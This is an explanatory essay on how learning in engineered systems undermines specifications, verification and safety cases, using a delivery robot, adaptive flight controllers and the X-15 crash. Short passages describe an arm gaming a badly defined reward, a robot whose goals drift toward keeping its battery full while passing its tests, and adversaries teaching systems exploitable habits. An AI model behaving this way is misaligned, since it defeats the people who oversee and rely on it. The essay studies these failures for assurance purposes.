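# Learning capabilities in engineered systems: better performance, wider inputs, new functions and new outcomes

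## Learning, specification and verification in engineered systems

An engineered system learns when experience lastingly changes how it responds to the same input. For example, a spam filter might block a message in March but let an identical one through in June because users kept moving such messages out of the junk folder, even though no programmer changed the filter's behaviour. Such changes can improve a system's performance on a function (a task with its own requirements) that it already has, widen the range of inputs it can handle, give it a new function, or alter the outcomes it works towards. They also make the system harder to approve, since approval rests largely on tests, which examine the system only as it was on the day of testing.

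### What counts as learning

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, counted any change as learning if it lets a system do the same task, or another task from the same population, "more efficiently and more effectively" the next time (*Why Should Machines Learn?*, 1983, quoted in Doyle, *On Rationality and Learning*, 1988). Kocabas (1991), in *A review of learning*, reports that Simon also required the change to be "more or less irreversible", so that the gain does not fade at once.

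Simon's definition drew objections in the year it appeared. Scott (1983), in *Learning*, argued that it was too broad, since a man who puts a new blade in his razor shaves better afterwards without having learned anything. Scott also found it too narrow. Someone who reads that Scott was born on a Tuesday has learned a fact, but it is hard to think of a task the fact would improve. His best example is Arthur Samuel's early checkers program, which adjusted itself as it played and became worse at beating strong opponents after games against weak ones. By Simon's definition, the same games had produced learning with respect to weak opponents but not strong ones.

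This is a serious gap for safety, because an approving authority needs to know when a system changes for the worse, and a definition based on improvement excludes such changes. It also excludes a system that takes up a task outside the original population, or one that does its old task as well as ever but to a different end. The remedy is to drop "better" and keep the rest, so that learning means a lasting change, caused by experience, in what the system does with the same input. The definition also needs a condition from Scott's own proposal, that learning builds a retrievable representation of a system's past interactions with its environment. A worn brake pad changes how a car responds to the same pressure on the pedal, and use caused the wear, but this is not learning because the pad holds no information about the past that the car could retrieve.

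Learning also differs from response. A thermostat that switches the heating on at 18 degrees and off at 21 responds to temperature, but its rule never changes. Similarly, a car may switch between a "dry road" and a "snow" setting when its wheels slip, but engineers wrote both settings in advance, and a given pattern of slip selects the same setting in the tenth winter as in the first. The engineers can test each setting, and each switch between them, before the car goes on sale.

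*A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (Tate, Grier and colleagues, 2016), a study from the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a US defence research institute, uses an engine controller to distinguish learning from responding. A controller that sets the mixture of fuel and air from the measured temperature only responds. If it also records temperatures and fuel consumption, and uses the record to work out which mixture burns the least fuel, it learns, because the relation between temperature and mixture changes as the record grows. A more ambitious controller also measures humidity, pressure and whatever else it can, and keeps refining its fuel-saving algorithm. Relationships between environment and behaviour may then emerge that traditional tests do not reveal.

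The word "adaptive" blurs this line in the technical literature. Under Glorioso's definition, which appears in *Models of Learning Systems* (1978), an adaptive system keeps responding acceptably, by some performance criterion, when its environment or its own structure changes. A good thermostat easily meets this definition. The EU's AI Act uses "adaptiveness" in a narrower sense. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), a non-binding reading of the Act, tie the term to self-learning during use, after which the same inputs may produce different results. Even this narrower sense has borderline cases, such as a chatbot that picks up a pattern from the text in its prompt and loses it when the conversation ends.

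### How training changes a neural network

Many current learning systems are neural networks. A neural network calculates its output in layers. Each layer multiplies its input numbers by adjustable numbers called parameters, adds up the results, and applies a simple non-linear function to the sums. The results go to the next layer, and the last layer produces the output. In a spam filter, the European Commission's example of learning from labelled data, the input is an e-mail in numerical form and the output is a score for how likely it is to be spam.

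At the start the parameters are more or less random and the scores are useless. Training improves them by small corrections. The training program runs an e-mail that a person has labelled "spam" or "not spam" through the network and measures how far the score lies from the label. This distance is the error, or loss. The program then calculates, for every parameter, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves the parameter a little way in the direction that lowers it. In symbols, for a parameter *w*, a loss *L* and a small step size *η*:

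new *w* = old *w* − *η* × (slope of *L* with respect to *w*)

A network with a single parameter illustrates how training works. Let the output be *w* times the input, with *w* = 0.5. For an input of 2, the output is 1. If the right answer is 3, the squared error is (1 − 3)² = 4, and the slope of the error with respect to *w* is 2 × (1 − 3) × 2 = −8. With a step size of 0.05, the new *w* is 0.5 − 0.05 × (−8) = 0.9. The output for the same input rises to 1.8, and the squared error falls to 1.44. Training a large network repeats this kind of correction for billions of parameters over an enormous number of examples.

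Often nobody can supply the right answer for each step. No engineer can label the correct electrical current for each joint of a robot arm at each hundredth of a second, but an engineer can score the result, say 1 if the arm ends up holding the object and 0 if it does not. This score is called a reward. In reinforcement learning, the arm tries many movements, and training adjusts the parameters so that movements that led to high reward become more probable. The reward is only a number used in a calculation, so any mistake in how its designers define it affects what the arm learns. If they score a closed gripper instead of a held object, the arm will learn to close its gripper whether or not it is holding the object.

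Training sets a network's parameters, so no person chooses them individually. This already makes such systems harder to approve by older methods. The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), notes in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* that conventional techniques assume a designer who can explain every aspect of the design. Designers of a trained network can explain the data, the reward and the training procedure, but they can seldom explain why a particular parameter has its value or what would go wrong if that value were different.

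### Who controls the change

A system may finish training before it goes into use, or it may keep learning in operation. The FAA calls the first kind "learned AI" and the second "learning AI". The difference matters to the regulator because the designer directly controls a learned algorithm, while a learning algorithm adapts in the environment where it operates.

In Simon's model, as Kocabas describes it, a learning system consists of an environment, a learning unit, a knowledge base and a performance unit. The learning unit uses information from the environment to improve the knowledge base, and the performance unit uses the knowledge base to carry out the task. In a neural network, the parameters are the knowledge base. If training ends before release, the customer gets the performance unit and a fixed knowledge base, while the learning unit stays with the developers. The developers choose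 the training data, decide when to stop training, test the result and can reject it before release. Urban Air Mobility News quotes the FAA's view that the safety assurance of such a system can take place during design and validation.

A system that learns in operation ships with its learning unit. The developers still choose the rule by which parameters change, and they can limit how far the changes go. But the system's experience comes from users, weather, traffic and anyone else nearby, and a change may take effect before any engineer has looked at it. Tate and colleagues warn that an adversary could use quiet, low-stakes periods to teach the system habits to exploit later, when the stakes are higher. Learning can also cause problems without an adversary. Military & Aerospace Electronics quotes the FAA's warning that learning AI "may adapt in a manner that degrades performance" and so weaken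 its original safety profile.

Many products fall in between. A company collects data from its machines in the field, retrains the network at headquarters and releases a new version every few months. Experience in use drives the changes, but the developer can test each version and decides whether to release it, so for purposes of control this is repeated training before release.

### Specification, verification and the safety case

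Engineers had a vocabulary for approving machines long before machines learned, and one example, a delivery drone, can carry most of it.

A *specification* is a statement, precise enough to check, of what a function must and must not do. One line of the drone's specification might require it to stay at least 5 metres from any building when winds are below 8 metres per second. Another might require it to reach the customer eventually. Tate and colleagues note a result from theoretical computer science that claims about a system's dependable behaviour break down into safety claims, about what will not happen, and liveness claims, about what must eventually happen. The first line is a safety claim, and a drone that never leaves the depot would satisfy it but would fail the second, which is a liveness claim.

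*Verification* means showing that the system meets its specification. Engineers can fly the drone past a few hundred buildings and measure the gap. They can also use mathematical techniques called formal methods. In model checking, for instance, a program searches every state that a model of the system can reach for one that breaks the specification. When there are too many states to search, engineers can simulate a large number of random flights and estimate the probability of failure from the share that fail. All these methods require a good specification. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), the report of a series of workshops, identifies the lack of clear, usable requirements for new kinds of autonomous system as a significant bottleneck for verification.

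*Validation* means showing that the specification is right for the people and setting concerned. If the drone meets its 5-metre requirement but stays outside somebody's bedroom window all evening, it has passed verification even though the specification is wrong.

A *hazard* is a condition that can lead to harm. High wind makes it hard for a drone to hold its path and estimate its own speed. A wrong speed estimate near a utility pole is a hazard even if the drone misses the pole.

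The *operational design domain* is the set of stated conditions, such as places, weather and speeds, in which an authority approves the system to work. Tate and colleagues describe this practice, without using the term, for a reconnaissance drone that plans its own flight paths. Its first licence would cover light winds over flat terrain. Later licences would add heavier winds or terrain with obstacles, but not both, and only the last would cover general operations.

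A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Its main claim might be that a drone will not crash into obstacles. A narrower claim, that the drone can detect man-made structures in flight, would support it. The evidence for that claim would include how the developers built the detector, what they proved about it and how it performed in trials. The argument linking the evidence to the claims matters as much as the evidence, because a thousand flights over open fields do not support a claim about cities. Topcu and colleagues conclude that such an argument is useful only in its intended context, and that assurance is "not once and for all".

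### The tested system and the system in use

The IDA study illustrates what learning does to this scheme with an aircraft that lands itself. The aircraft touches down with ordinary sensor readings and an ordinary instruction to land on the runway, and its brakes overheat. An aircraft that does not learn would land the same way next time, but one that learns may change its landing parameters to brake more gradually, use more of the runway or come in more slowly. It then responds differently to the same airspeed, sensor readings and instruction.

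Each of these remedies is sensible, but each affects something that the original tests had settled. Gentler braking needs a longer runway, so an airfield that was long enough last month may now be too short. A slower approach leaves less margin above the speed at which the wings stop giving enough lift. Suppose that the manufacturer's safety case had rested on 3,000 test landings without a failure. If those landings were independent and typical of service, the manufacturer could claim with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about one landing in a thousand fails. But that claim applies only to the aircraft with its old parameters, because no test landings have been made with the new ones.

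The old results still apply if somebody can show that the old and new behaviour differ too little to matter anywhere in the operational design domain. Nobody has to show this for a thermostat, because its rule never changes. For the learning aircraft, it is a separate claim that needs its own evidence, which the 3,000 landings do not provide.

More thorough testing cannot easily solve the problem. Testers can switch the learning off, as Tate and colleagues suggest for baseline measurements, but the results then describe an aircraft that will soon change in service. If they leave it on, the test inputs themselves cause adaptation, so the aircraft changes during the test programme. For the learning engine controller, the IDA study recommends testing at several levels of experience and testing the adjustment algorithm directly. This is better than either option, but it covers only a sample of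 the experiences a system might have, and the order of those experiences may also matter.

A system whose parameters are frozen at release stays as tested, but its inputs in use may drift away from those in the tests, which engineers call distribution shift. A frozen network can therefore fail in a new setting, though engineers still know which system their test results describe. When a system keeps learning in operation, the system and its setting can both change at once. The IDA study concludes that for adaptive systems, and learning systems in particular, there may be no "end of test phase", and a licence would need periodic renewal.

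## Four learning capabilities and how they differ

The aircraft with the overheated brakes changed how it landed, but its task, operating conditions and purpose stayed the same. Learning can change those too. A delivery robot might learn to brake more smoothly, cope with snow or open doors, or it might start to prioritize another aim over its deliveries. Each of these four changes weakens a different part of the case that the robot is safe, so they need exact definitions.

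### Functions, domains, specifications and outcomes

At any moment a system has a list of functions and a ranking of outcomes. Three things describe each function, where *i* is its number on the list:

- *fᵢ* is the behaviour: the output or action that the system produces for each input, and how quickly it does so.
- *Xᵢ* is the input domain: the range of inputs over which the function should meet its specification.
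- *Sᵢ* is the specification: the outputs that count as acceptable for each input in *Xᵢ*.

The function meets its specification if *Sᵢ* accepts the output *fᵢ*(*x*) for every input *x* in *Xᵢ*. Sensors and motors are noisy, so real specifications often require this only with a stated probability.

*U* is a system's ranking of outcomes. When the system could bring about either of two states of the world, the one it acts to bring about ranks higher in *U*. Some systems contain this ranking explicitly, as a score that a planning program maximises. In others, *U* only summarises what the system regularly does when it has a choice.

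Tate and colleagues set out requirements for a driverless lorry in similar terms. Some are pass-or-fail limits, such as stopping within a set distance of a red light. Others are matters of degree, such as how early the lorry arrives. The rest state the conditions in which the lorry may work, such as on federal and state roads and with every tyre between 50 and 60 pounds per square inch. The limits correspond to *S* and the conditions to *X*, while the matters of degree let us compare one *f* with another. None of these groups corresponds to *U*. A dispatcher supplies the destination, and Tate and colleagues assume that the lorry will try to get there.

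### A delivery robot that learns

Consider a robot that carries meals and parcels along pavements from a shop to nearby homes. It travels at 1.5 metres per second, about walking pace, finds obstacles with cameras, and hands over its load with a small arm. Its braking specification requires it to stop at least 0.3 metres short of a person who steps out 1.5 metres ahead. The manufacturer has tested 2,000 such stops on dry and wet pavements. (All the robot's figures are illustrative.)

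*Better performance* means that *fᵢ* changes while *Xᵢ*, *Sᵢ*, the list of functions and *U* stay the same. At first the robot slows at 2 metres per second squared. It travels 0.15 metres during its 0.1-second reaction time and another 1.5² ÷ (2 × 2) = 0.56 metres while braking, which leaves 0.79 metres between it and the person. But hard stops spill soup, and a sensor in the load compartment records every jolt. The robot learns from this record to slow at 1.2 metres per second squared. It now needs 1.09 metres to stop, including the reaction distance, and leaves 0.41 metres, which still satisfies the specification.

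Less soup spills, but the safety margin beyond the required 0.3 metres has shrunk from 0.49 to 0.11 metres. Improvement is always relative to some measure, and the measure that drives the learning may not appear in the specification. Tate and colleagues observe that qualities such as comfortable acceleration are much harder to turn into checkable standards than traffic laws are. The definition therefore covers any change to *fᵢ* alone, including one that makes the robot worse.

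*Wider inputs* means that *Xᵢ* grows while the requirement in *Sᵢ* stays the same. Suppose that on packed snow the wheels slip if the robot brakes at more than 0.8 metres per second squared. At its usual speed it would need 1.56 metres to stop, and it would hit the person. After some supervised outings it learns to travel at 1.2 metres per second on snow, which shortens its stopping distance to 1.02 metres. The robot must still stop 0.3 metres short of the person, but it can now do so in more kinds of weather.

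Strictly, learning enlarges only the set of inputs on which the robot *does* meet its specification. *Xᵢ* is the set on which it *should*, and this grows only when the manufacturer starts sending the robot out in snow, or when a robot that decides for itself when to set out starts going out in snow. A robot that can handle snow stays indoors unnecessarily on some days if *Xᵢ* excludes snow, but people can get hurt if *Xᵢ* includes snow before the robot can handle it. The difference between the two sets is hard to measure because, as Leahy and colleagues (2024) point out in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, such systems meet too many kinds of situations for exhaustive testing to be the main means of verification. Testers sample some conditions and assume that the sample represents the rest.

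Widening the domain of one function may not widen the conditions in which the whole system can operate. Tate and colleagues describe a lorry whose localisation works in many environments and whose path planner can handle different types of terrain, but whose drivetrain needs smooth tarmac. The lorry can therefore be licensed only for smooth tarmac. Similarly, a robot that has learned to brake on snow should still stay indoors if its cameras cannot find a kerb under the snow.

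*New functions* means that the list gains an entry, with its own *f*, *X* and *S*. The robot's arm was meant for handing over parcels, but the robot learns to press down door handles with it and push the doors open. Unlike with wider inputs, no existing specification can be used to judge the new behaviour. The braking specification applies to a stop on snow, even though nobody has tested one, but the robot's specifications don't cover how hard it may push a door, whether it must check for a child on the other side, whether it should close the door afterwards, or which doors it may open. Learning has supplied only the *f*, and people still have to write the *X* and the *S* before anyone can verify the new behaviour.

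*New outcomes* means that *U* changes. At first, the robot delivers a parcel even if this leaves its battery at 30 per cent. Later, it puts a full battery before its deliveries. It still brakes smoothly, slows down on snow and opens doors without hitting anyone, but it now uses these skills to reach a wall socket in a stranger's hallway. Given a destination, every function works as it did in its tests, but the robot now chooses different destinations. This might happen because designers let the robot set its own priorities or because training went wrong. The definition covers both cases.

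One update can make several of these changes. If one neural network controls both the arm and the brakes, training it to open doors may also alter the braking. Engineers should then record both the new function and the changed *fᵢ*, and look for evidence on each.

### What each change undermines

Each capability undermines a different part of the original robot's safety case, which relied on test results, assumptions about the test conditions, a list of requirements and hazards, and a judgement that these requirements were the right ones.

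| Capability | What changes | The delivery robot | What it undermines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better performance | *fᵢ* | Brakes more smoothly | The test results, which describe stops that the robot no longer makes |
| Wider inputs | *Xᵢ* | Copes with snow | The assumed conditions of the tests, which covered only dry and wet pavements |
| New functions | The list of functions | Opens doors | The list of requirements and hazards, which has no entry for fingers trapped in a door |
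| New outcomes | *U* | Puts a full battery before its deliveries | The standard by which people judged the requirements right, which assumed a robot that acts to deliver |

This mapping follows from the definitions, not from experiments. It identifies the part of the safety case that a change is bound to affect, though other parts may fail too. In practice, it shows which evidence would be wasted. Another 10,000 stops on dry pavement would help replace the results that smoother braking has made obsolete, but would show very little about snow and nothing about doors.

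A change in *U*, shown in the last row, can leave every requirement satisfied because requirements are never complete. The people who wrote the robot's specifications did not forbid it to occupy a socket in a private hallway, because a robot whose purpose is to deliver parcels has no reason to go there. They judged their list long enough for a robot with that purpose. Once the purpose changes, the same list may omit the most important hazards.

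A good specification can catch some symptoms of the change. If the robot must deliver every meal within an hour, it will fail as soon as it starts to wait by the charger, which is a good reason to write such requirements. But a robot that delivers each meal in 50 minutes and spends the other ten in somebody's hallway would pass. A longer list of requirements would catch more misbehaviour, but the people writing it can only include what they think of, and they think of it with a particular purpose in mind.

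In the row for better performance, "*fᵢ* alone" describes where a change starts. Engineers still have to follow its effects through the rest of the system, because functions pass information to one another and a change in one *f* can alter the inputs of the next. In Tate and colleagues' lorry example, the component that decides whether to halt at a stop sign requires the sign's position with an error below 2 cubic metres at a range of 50 metres. The component that locates the sign is guaranteed to keep the error below 1. If learning raised that error to 1.5, it would still be within the limit for the decision. If the error rose to 2.5, the decision would become unreliable, even though the software that makes it had not changed.

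### Other ways to divide learning

Verification research also has a well-developed fourfold scheme, but it classifies research challenges rather than ways a system can change. In a set of slides, Redfield (2019) groups 26 challenges, which date from 2014, under abstraction, models, test and tools. These headings cover the difficulties of the people who do the verifying, such as how detailed a simulation has to be. A later slide adds learning as another heading without subdividing it, and Redfield remarks that new challenges, such as deep learning, were arriving faster than researchers could solve the old ones.

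Three other schemes do divide learning itself, and each draws a line that the four capabilities leave out.

The oldest distinction is whether a system has gained knowledge. Dietterich, in *A Knowledge Level Analysis of Learning Programs*, describes a program by the knowledge and goals that would make its behaviour rational, assuming unlimited time to compute. If this description changes over time, the program has learned at the knowledge level. If the program only becomes more efficient, Dietterich calls the change symbol-level learning.

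Dietterich's example is a program that decides whether it is safe to stack one object on another. It can prove the right answer for any two objects from a general theory, but the proofs are slow. Someone shows it an object with a volume of 3 and a density of 2 safely stacked on one with a volume of 5 and a density of 4. The program proves that this pair is safe, then generalises the proof into a rule that the upper object's volume times its density must be less than the lower one's. From then on it needs only two multiplications and a comparison. The program is now much faster, but the old version would have given the same answers with unlimited time, so by his definition it has learned nothing at the knowledge level. A database that accepts the facts that all men are mortal and that Socrates is a man has learned at that level, although people do not usually call databases learning systems.

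The stacking program and the smoother brakes both count as better performance, but Dietterich's distinction shows that they need different evidence. An engineer can check the stacking program's rule against the slow proofs. If the two agree, the old results about which stacks are safe still hold, and only the timing needs new tests. Faster decisions can matter a good deal, because the delivery robot travels 7.5 centimetres in 0.05 seconds when moving at 1.5 metres per second. However, the faster rule is only as good as the theory behind it, so if the theory ignores fragile objects, the rule will too. The new braking habit has no slower, authoritative version to check it against, and neither do most neural networks trained on examples.

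Dietterich counts goals as part of a system's knowledge, so a new fact and a new goal fall into the same class. This loses the distinction in the table that matters most for safety, but the reason for it is that goals and beliefs are hard to tell apart from outside. Dietterich imagines an agent called Garfield that opens a refrigerator and eats everything inside. Garfield may be hungry, he may have the goal of maximising his weight, or he may believe that the refrigerator will explode unless he empties it. All three explanations fit what he did, and observers choose between them using their own knowledge of what is plausible.

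The delivery robot presents the same problem. If it stays beside its charger on a snowy morning, it may now rank a full battery above its deliveries, or its map may wrongly mark the streets as closed. A tester could find out which by correcting the map and watching whether the robot sets out. But each such test rules out only the explanations that somebody has thought of, so any claim about *U* is an inference from behaviour unless engineers can find the ranking inside the system and read it.

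Tate and colleagues classify systems by how much of the learning process is fixed in advance. Of the three engine controllers described earlier, the one that only responds to temperature shows *adaptation*, the one that learns from its fuel record shows *knowledge-based learning*, and the one that keeps refining its own algorithm shows *behavioural-based learning*. Both kinds of learning count as better performance because the controller still does the same job in the same conditions under the same specification.

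Yet they are not equally easy to assure. Suppose one delivery robot learns by tuning only its braking rate, between 1.2 and 2 metres per second squared. Engineers can test both ends of that range and several points between them. A second robot searches its whole sensor log for anything that predicts a spill. It may end up braking differently after dark, with heavy parcels or on red paving, and nobody will know which of these conditions to test until the change has happened. After a month, both robots might brake identically on the test track. The four capabilities describe only what has changed so far, so they don't capture this difference in what could change next.

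The same study sorts adaptation by how the surroundings behave. A closed road is an example of *static uncertainty*, because the road does not react to the lorry. Other drivers do react, and if they react predictably, this is *dynamic uncertainty*. *Evolutionary uncertainty* arises when the people or systems outside change their behaviour over time, as an opponent that learns would. All three may count as wider inputs, but test evidence stays valid for longer in some cases than in others. Snow does not react to the robot, so tests of how slippery it is will still apply next winter. Children who discover that the robot stops for anyone who steps in front of it may start doing so for fun, and earlier tests would then no longer represent the street. Tate and colleagues therefore want a system's requirements to state which requirements may be temporary.

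The most recent of the three schemes classifies learning by which parts of the system change. In *Beyond Predefined Learning Objects*, Su (2026) argues that robots should be able to revise more than the parameters of a fixed model. Su lists five "learning objects": the robot's input features, its output categories, its model, its action routines, and the relations between them. (Su's *X* stands for input features such as colour or weight, not the range of situations that *Xᵢ* stands for here.) The robot looks for signs that one of these objects is out of date, gathers evidence, forms a candidate update and verifies it before accepting it.

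Su tested the idea in small simulations, running each experiment 30 times. In one, a simulated robot had to distinguish bananas, apples, cups and bottles. Using only shape and size, it was right 41.9 per cent of the time. Adding features at random raised this to 70.4 per cent. Su's method, which checked candidate features such as colour and texture before adopting them, reached 84.5 per cent, though it had to collect more evidence. Another experiment introduced oranges to systems that had categories only for apples, bananas and cups. A conventional classifier assigned every orange to one of the old categories. A detector of unknown objects flagged 99.7 per cent of the new samples but could do nothing more with them. Su's method formed the new category in every run and lost almost no accuracy on the old ones.

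These results show that the mechanism works in a setting designed to require it, but they are too limited to support claims about robots in real streets. The list of learning objects is still useful to a safety engineer because it shows where new dependencies come from. A robot that learns to recognise objects by colour also becomes dependent on its colour camera and on the lighting. A camera fault that used to be harmless then becomes a hazard, even if the only visible effect of the learning is higher accuracy.

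A subtler example comes from Su's washing-machine experiment, in which a simulated robot had to select the quick-wash mode. At first it pressed a button, checked the display and repeated, which took 13 actions. From earlier successes it learned that a fixed number of presses after switching on was enough, which took 4 actions. A trial-and-error method found an equally short routine, but 29.3 per cent of its attempts during learning failed, compared with none for Su's method. A routine that counts presses instead of checking the display after each one is more efficient but reliable in fewer conditions, because it works only if the machine always starts in the same mode.

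Su's list of objects that the robot may revise does not include the outcome, or goal, even though the paper's introduction names task goals among the things that existing methods fix in advance. The shorter routine is an improvement only because it reaches the same goal as the longer one, and the robot verifies each new routine by whether it achieves that goal. If the goal could also change, the robot would need another way to verify its routines.

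## Better performance on an existing function

When a system's function, inputs and outcomes all stay fixed, engineers can judge each change by whether the system does the same job better. Aircraft engineers have worked on such systems since the 1950s, so flight control has an unusually long record of what this kind of learning can do and how it fails. Yet Konatala, Müller and colleagues (2024) note in *Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control* that the FAA had certified no adaptive flight control system for US national airspace.

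### How an adaptive controller learns

A flight controller compares the aircraft's motion with what the pilot has asked for and moves the control surfaces to reduce the difference. Numbers called gains set how strongly it reacts. Many aircraft look up their gains in a table by speed and altitude. They respond to changing conditions without learning, like the car that switches to its snow setting. But no table can cover every damaged wing or jammed rudder, because damage can take infinitely many forms, as Jacklin (2008) points out in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*.

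An adaptive controller works out its gains in flight. According to Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues in *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools*, nearly all such controllers calculate a parameter's new value by adding the product of the error and a learning gain to the old value. The learning gain does the same job as the step size *η* in neural network training.

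A simplified aircraft shows the steps. Suppose the pilot asks for the nose to rise at *r* = 1 degree per second. The aircraft's actual rate is *b* × *k* × *r*, where *k* is the controller's gain and *b* is the effectiveness of the elevator, the tail surface that pitches the nose up and down. Both start at 1, so the aircraft does exactly what the pilot asks. Then damage halves *b*. The actual rate drops to 0.5, which leaves an error of 0.5, and the controller corrects its gain:

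new *k* = old *k* + *η* × error × *r*

With *η* = 0.5, the gain rises to 1.25. The aircraft now pitches at 0.625 degrees per second, the error is 0.375, and the next update raises the gain to 1.44. Each update removes a quarter of the remaining error. The gain approaches 2, the value at which the aircraft handles as it did before the damage.

### What a stability proof guarantees

This example is simple enough to show exactly when the learning works. Each update multiplies the error by 1 − *η* × *b* × *r*², which is 0.75 here. The error shrinks toward zero if that factor lies between −1 and 1, so *η* × *b* × *r*² must lie between 0 and 2. Real aircraft need harder mathematics, usually a method named after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. Engineers define a single number that combines all the errors and prove that it can never increase.

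Such a proof guarantees that the errors stay within limits, and often that the aircraft eventually follows its commands. It covers only flights that meet its assumptions, but it covers all of those, including untested flights. The assumptions are easy to break.

Suppose the designers choose *η* = 3 to make the controller learn faster. With the damaged elevator the factor is −0.5, so the nose overshoots a little and soon settles. If the aircraft then dives into denser air and *b* doubles to 1, the factor becomes −2. Each correction then produces an error twice as large in the opposite direction, and the nose swings up and down more and more violently. A large command can also cause growing swings. With *η* and *b* both at 0.5, a pilot who asks for 3 degrees per second makes the factor −1.25. Nguyen (2018), in *Verification and Validation Challenges for Adaptive Flight Control of Complex Autonomous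 Systems*, lists pilot commands, the aircraft's initial state and any dynamics the designers left out of their model among the things that affect stability.

Quiet flight causes a different problem. When the pilot asks for nothing, the little error left to learn from is mostly sensor noise. Suppose the pilot of the damaged aircraft asks for only 0.01 degrees per second while a faulty sensor reads 0.1 too low. The controller keeps raising its gain from 2 towards 22 to make up the apparent shortfall. At 100 updates a second, the gain gets more than halfway there in seven minutes, while the aircraft barely moves. If the gain reaches 22 and the pilot then asks for 1 degree per second, the nose rises at 11 degrees per second.

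Nguyen calls this parameter drift and warns that a small disturbance can drive a parameter up without limit. Designers can cap the parameter, but then the aircraft follows commands less closely. They can also switch the learning off whenever the error is small, or add small deliberate movements so that the controller always has informative data. Jacklin notes that these movements make steady flight less accurate, and that such fixes are hard to verify.

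Even when every assumption holds, the proof may not guarantee what the specification requires. In the example, the error takes six updates to fall below a tenth of the command, and the proof is valid whether those updates take a tenth of a second or a minute. Jacklin and colleagues write that a learning system that flies an aircraft may have only a few seconds to learn something useful, and that no general method guarantees this without assumptions about the initial conditions and the aircraft's dynamics. According to Nguyen, standard Lyapunov theory also cannot predict how close a stable system is to becoming unstable, a safety margin that engineers routinely calculate for conventional controllers.

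### The X-15 crash

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that flew 199 times between 1959 and 1968. One of the three built, the X-15-3, had an adaptive controller called the MH-96. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, by Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, describes how the MH-96 set its gains. The controller checked its own output for oscillations of about half a cycle per second, the likely first sign of instability. It lowered the gain if they exceeded a fixed threshold and raised it otherwise, so the gain stayed as high as stability seemed to allow.

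The X-15-3's adaptive flight control system worked very well by ordinary measures. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* describes its evaluation at altitudes up to 354,200 feet (108 kilometres). Pilots generally rated the X-15-3 as highly as the two X-15s with conventional control systems, or higher, and its advantage was clearest during re-entry, when flying conditions changed fastest.

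In *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct the 65th flight of the X-15-3, flown by Major Michael Adams on 15 November 1967. One minute after launch, the motor of an experimental probe began to arc and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system. Warning lights came on for the flight computer and instruments, and Adams reported that he had lost his pitch and roll dampers. Ground control kept telling him he looked good. The aircraft drifted sideways as it passed its peak of about 260,000 feet, and it went into a spin on the way down. After three turns it came out of the spin into an inverted dive. Seven seconds later the MH-96 began to oscillate, driving the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate of 26 degrees per second. After another 17 seconds the aircraft broke up, and Adams was killed.

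Barshi and colleagues conclude that the loads from these oscillations destroyed the aircraft. Engineers already knew that the MH-96 tended to oscillate when its gain was near the maximum. But the controller was the last of several causes. Managers had not required environmental tests of the probe, the pilot's main instrument had two easily confused modes, and ground control could probably have saved the flight by aborting it early. Adams also apparently forgot to disengage the MH-96 when he switched to manual control. Disengaging it would probably have prevented the oscillations. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) likewise attributes the loss of control to electrical, flight-control and instrument failures together. The aircraft was nevertheless the first and only crewed aerospace vehicle with adaptive flight control to be lost with its crew, according to *A Comprehensive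 Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014).

Dydek and colleagues asked whether modern control theory would have saved the aircraft. They simulated the X-15 with a reconstructed MH-96 and made the right-hand combined pitch and roll surface 80 per cent less effective. The simulated aircraft drifted, spun and dived much as the real one had. When they replaced the MH-96 with a controller designed with a stability proof, the simulated aircraft recovered and completed the manoeuvre. They concluded that with such a controller every X-15 flight would have ended safely.

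That conclusion goes too far, because their theory explicitly allowed for a loss of control effectiveness and for control surfaces that reach their limits. The simulation therefore tested the new controller on a problem it was designed to solve. The 80 per cent loss was also an assumption about what the electrical fault did, and the simulation could not reproduce Adams's recovery from the spin. The experiment is good evidence that a proof helps against a failure covered by its assumptions, but much weaker evidence about a flight with intermittent power, misleading instruments and an overloaded pilot.

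### Improving a policy by reinforcement learning

The designers of an adaptive controller write the rule that turns an error into a new gain. In reinforcement learning, designers supply a score, and the system searches for a better *policy*, the rule that selects an action in each situation. Konatala and colleagues flew such a system on a Cessna Citation II, a business jet used for research, and describe the flights as the first demonstration of this kind of learning on an aircraft in its certification class.

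The system repeats three steps. First, 1,000 times a second, it uses recent sensor readings to estimate how a small movement of each control surface changes the aircraft's motion. Second, 20 times a second, it evaluates the current policy by estimating the total future penalty of continuing with it. For pitch control, the penalty at each moment is 50 times the squared tracking error plus a smaller term for control effort. Future penalties are multiplied by 0.4 for each time step ahead, so a penalty three time steps ahead counts for 6.4 per cent of its full value. Third, the system improves the policy by choosing the movement with the lowest estimated total penalty.

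If the estimates were exact, the new policy could never score worse than the old one. But they come from noisy sensors and a simplified model valid only near the current flight condition, so an update meant to improve the policy can make it worse. The score itself may also be flawed, as it was for the robot arm rewarded for a closed gripper.

The team wrote 15 specifications for the controller and tested 11. The other four concerned turbulence, the accuracy and smoothness of the response, handling qualities and engine failure. Engine failure is a notable omission because the purpose of the research was to cope with faults. As an indirect test, the team checked whether the controller could adapt when the crew lowered the flaps or landing gear.

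The Citation robustness test is more demanding than a set of typical cases. The team used a search algorithm to look for the combination of errors in the aircraft model that made the controller perform worst, then retuned the controller for that case. But the search could change the effectiveness of a control surface by only 10 per cent either way. The X-15 simulation removed 80 per cent, so passing the Citation test would be weak evidence that a controller could handle damage on that scale.

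### Why a better average does not show a safer system

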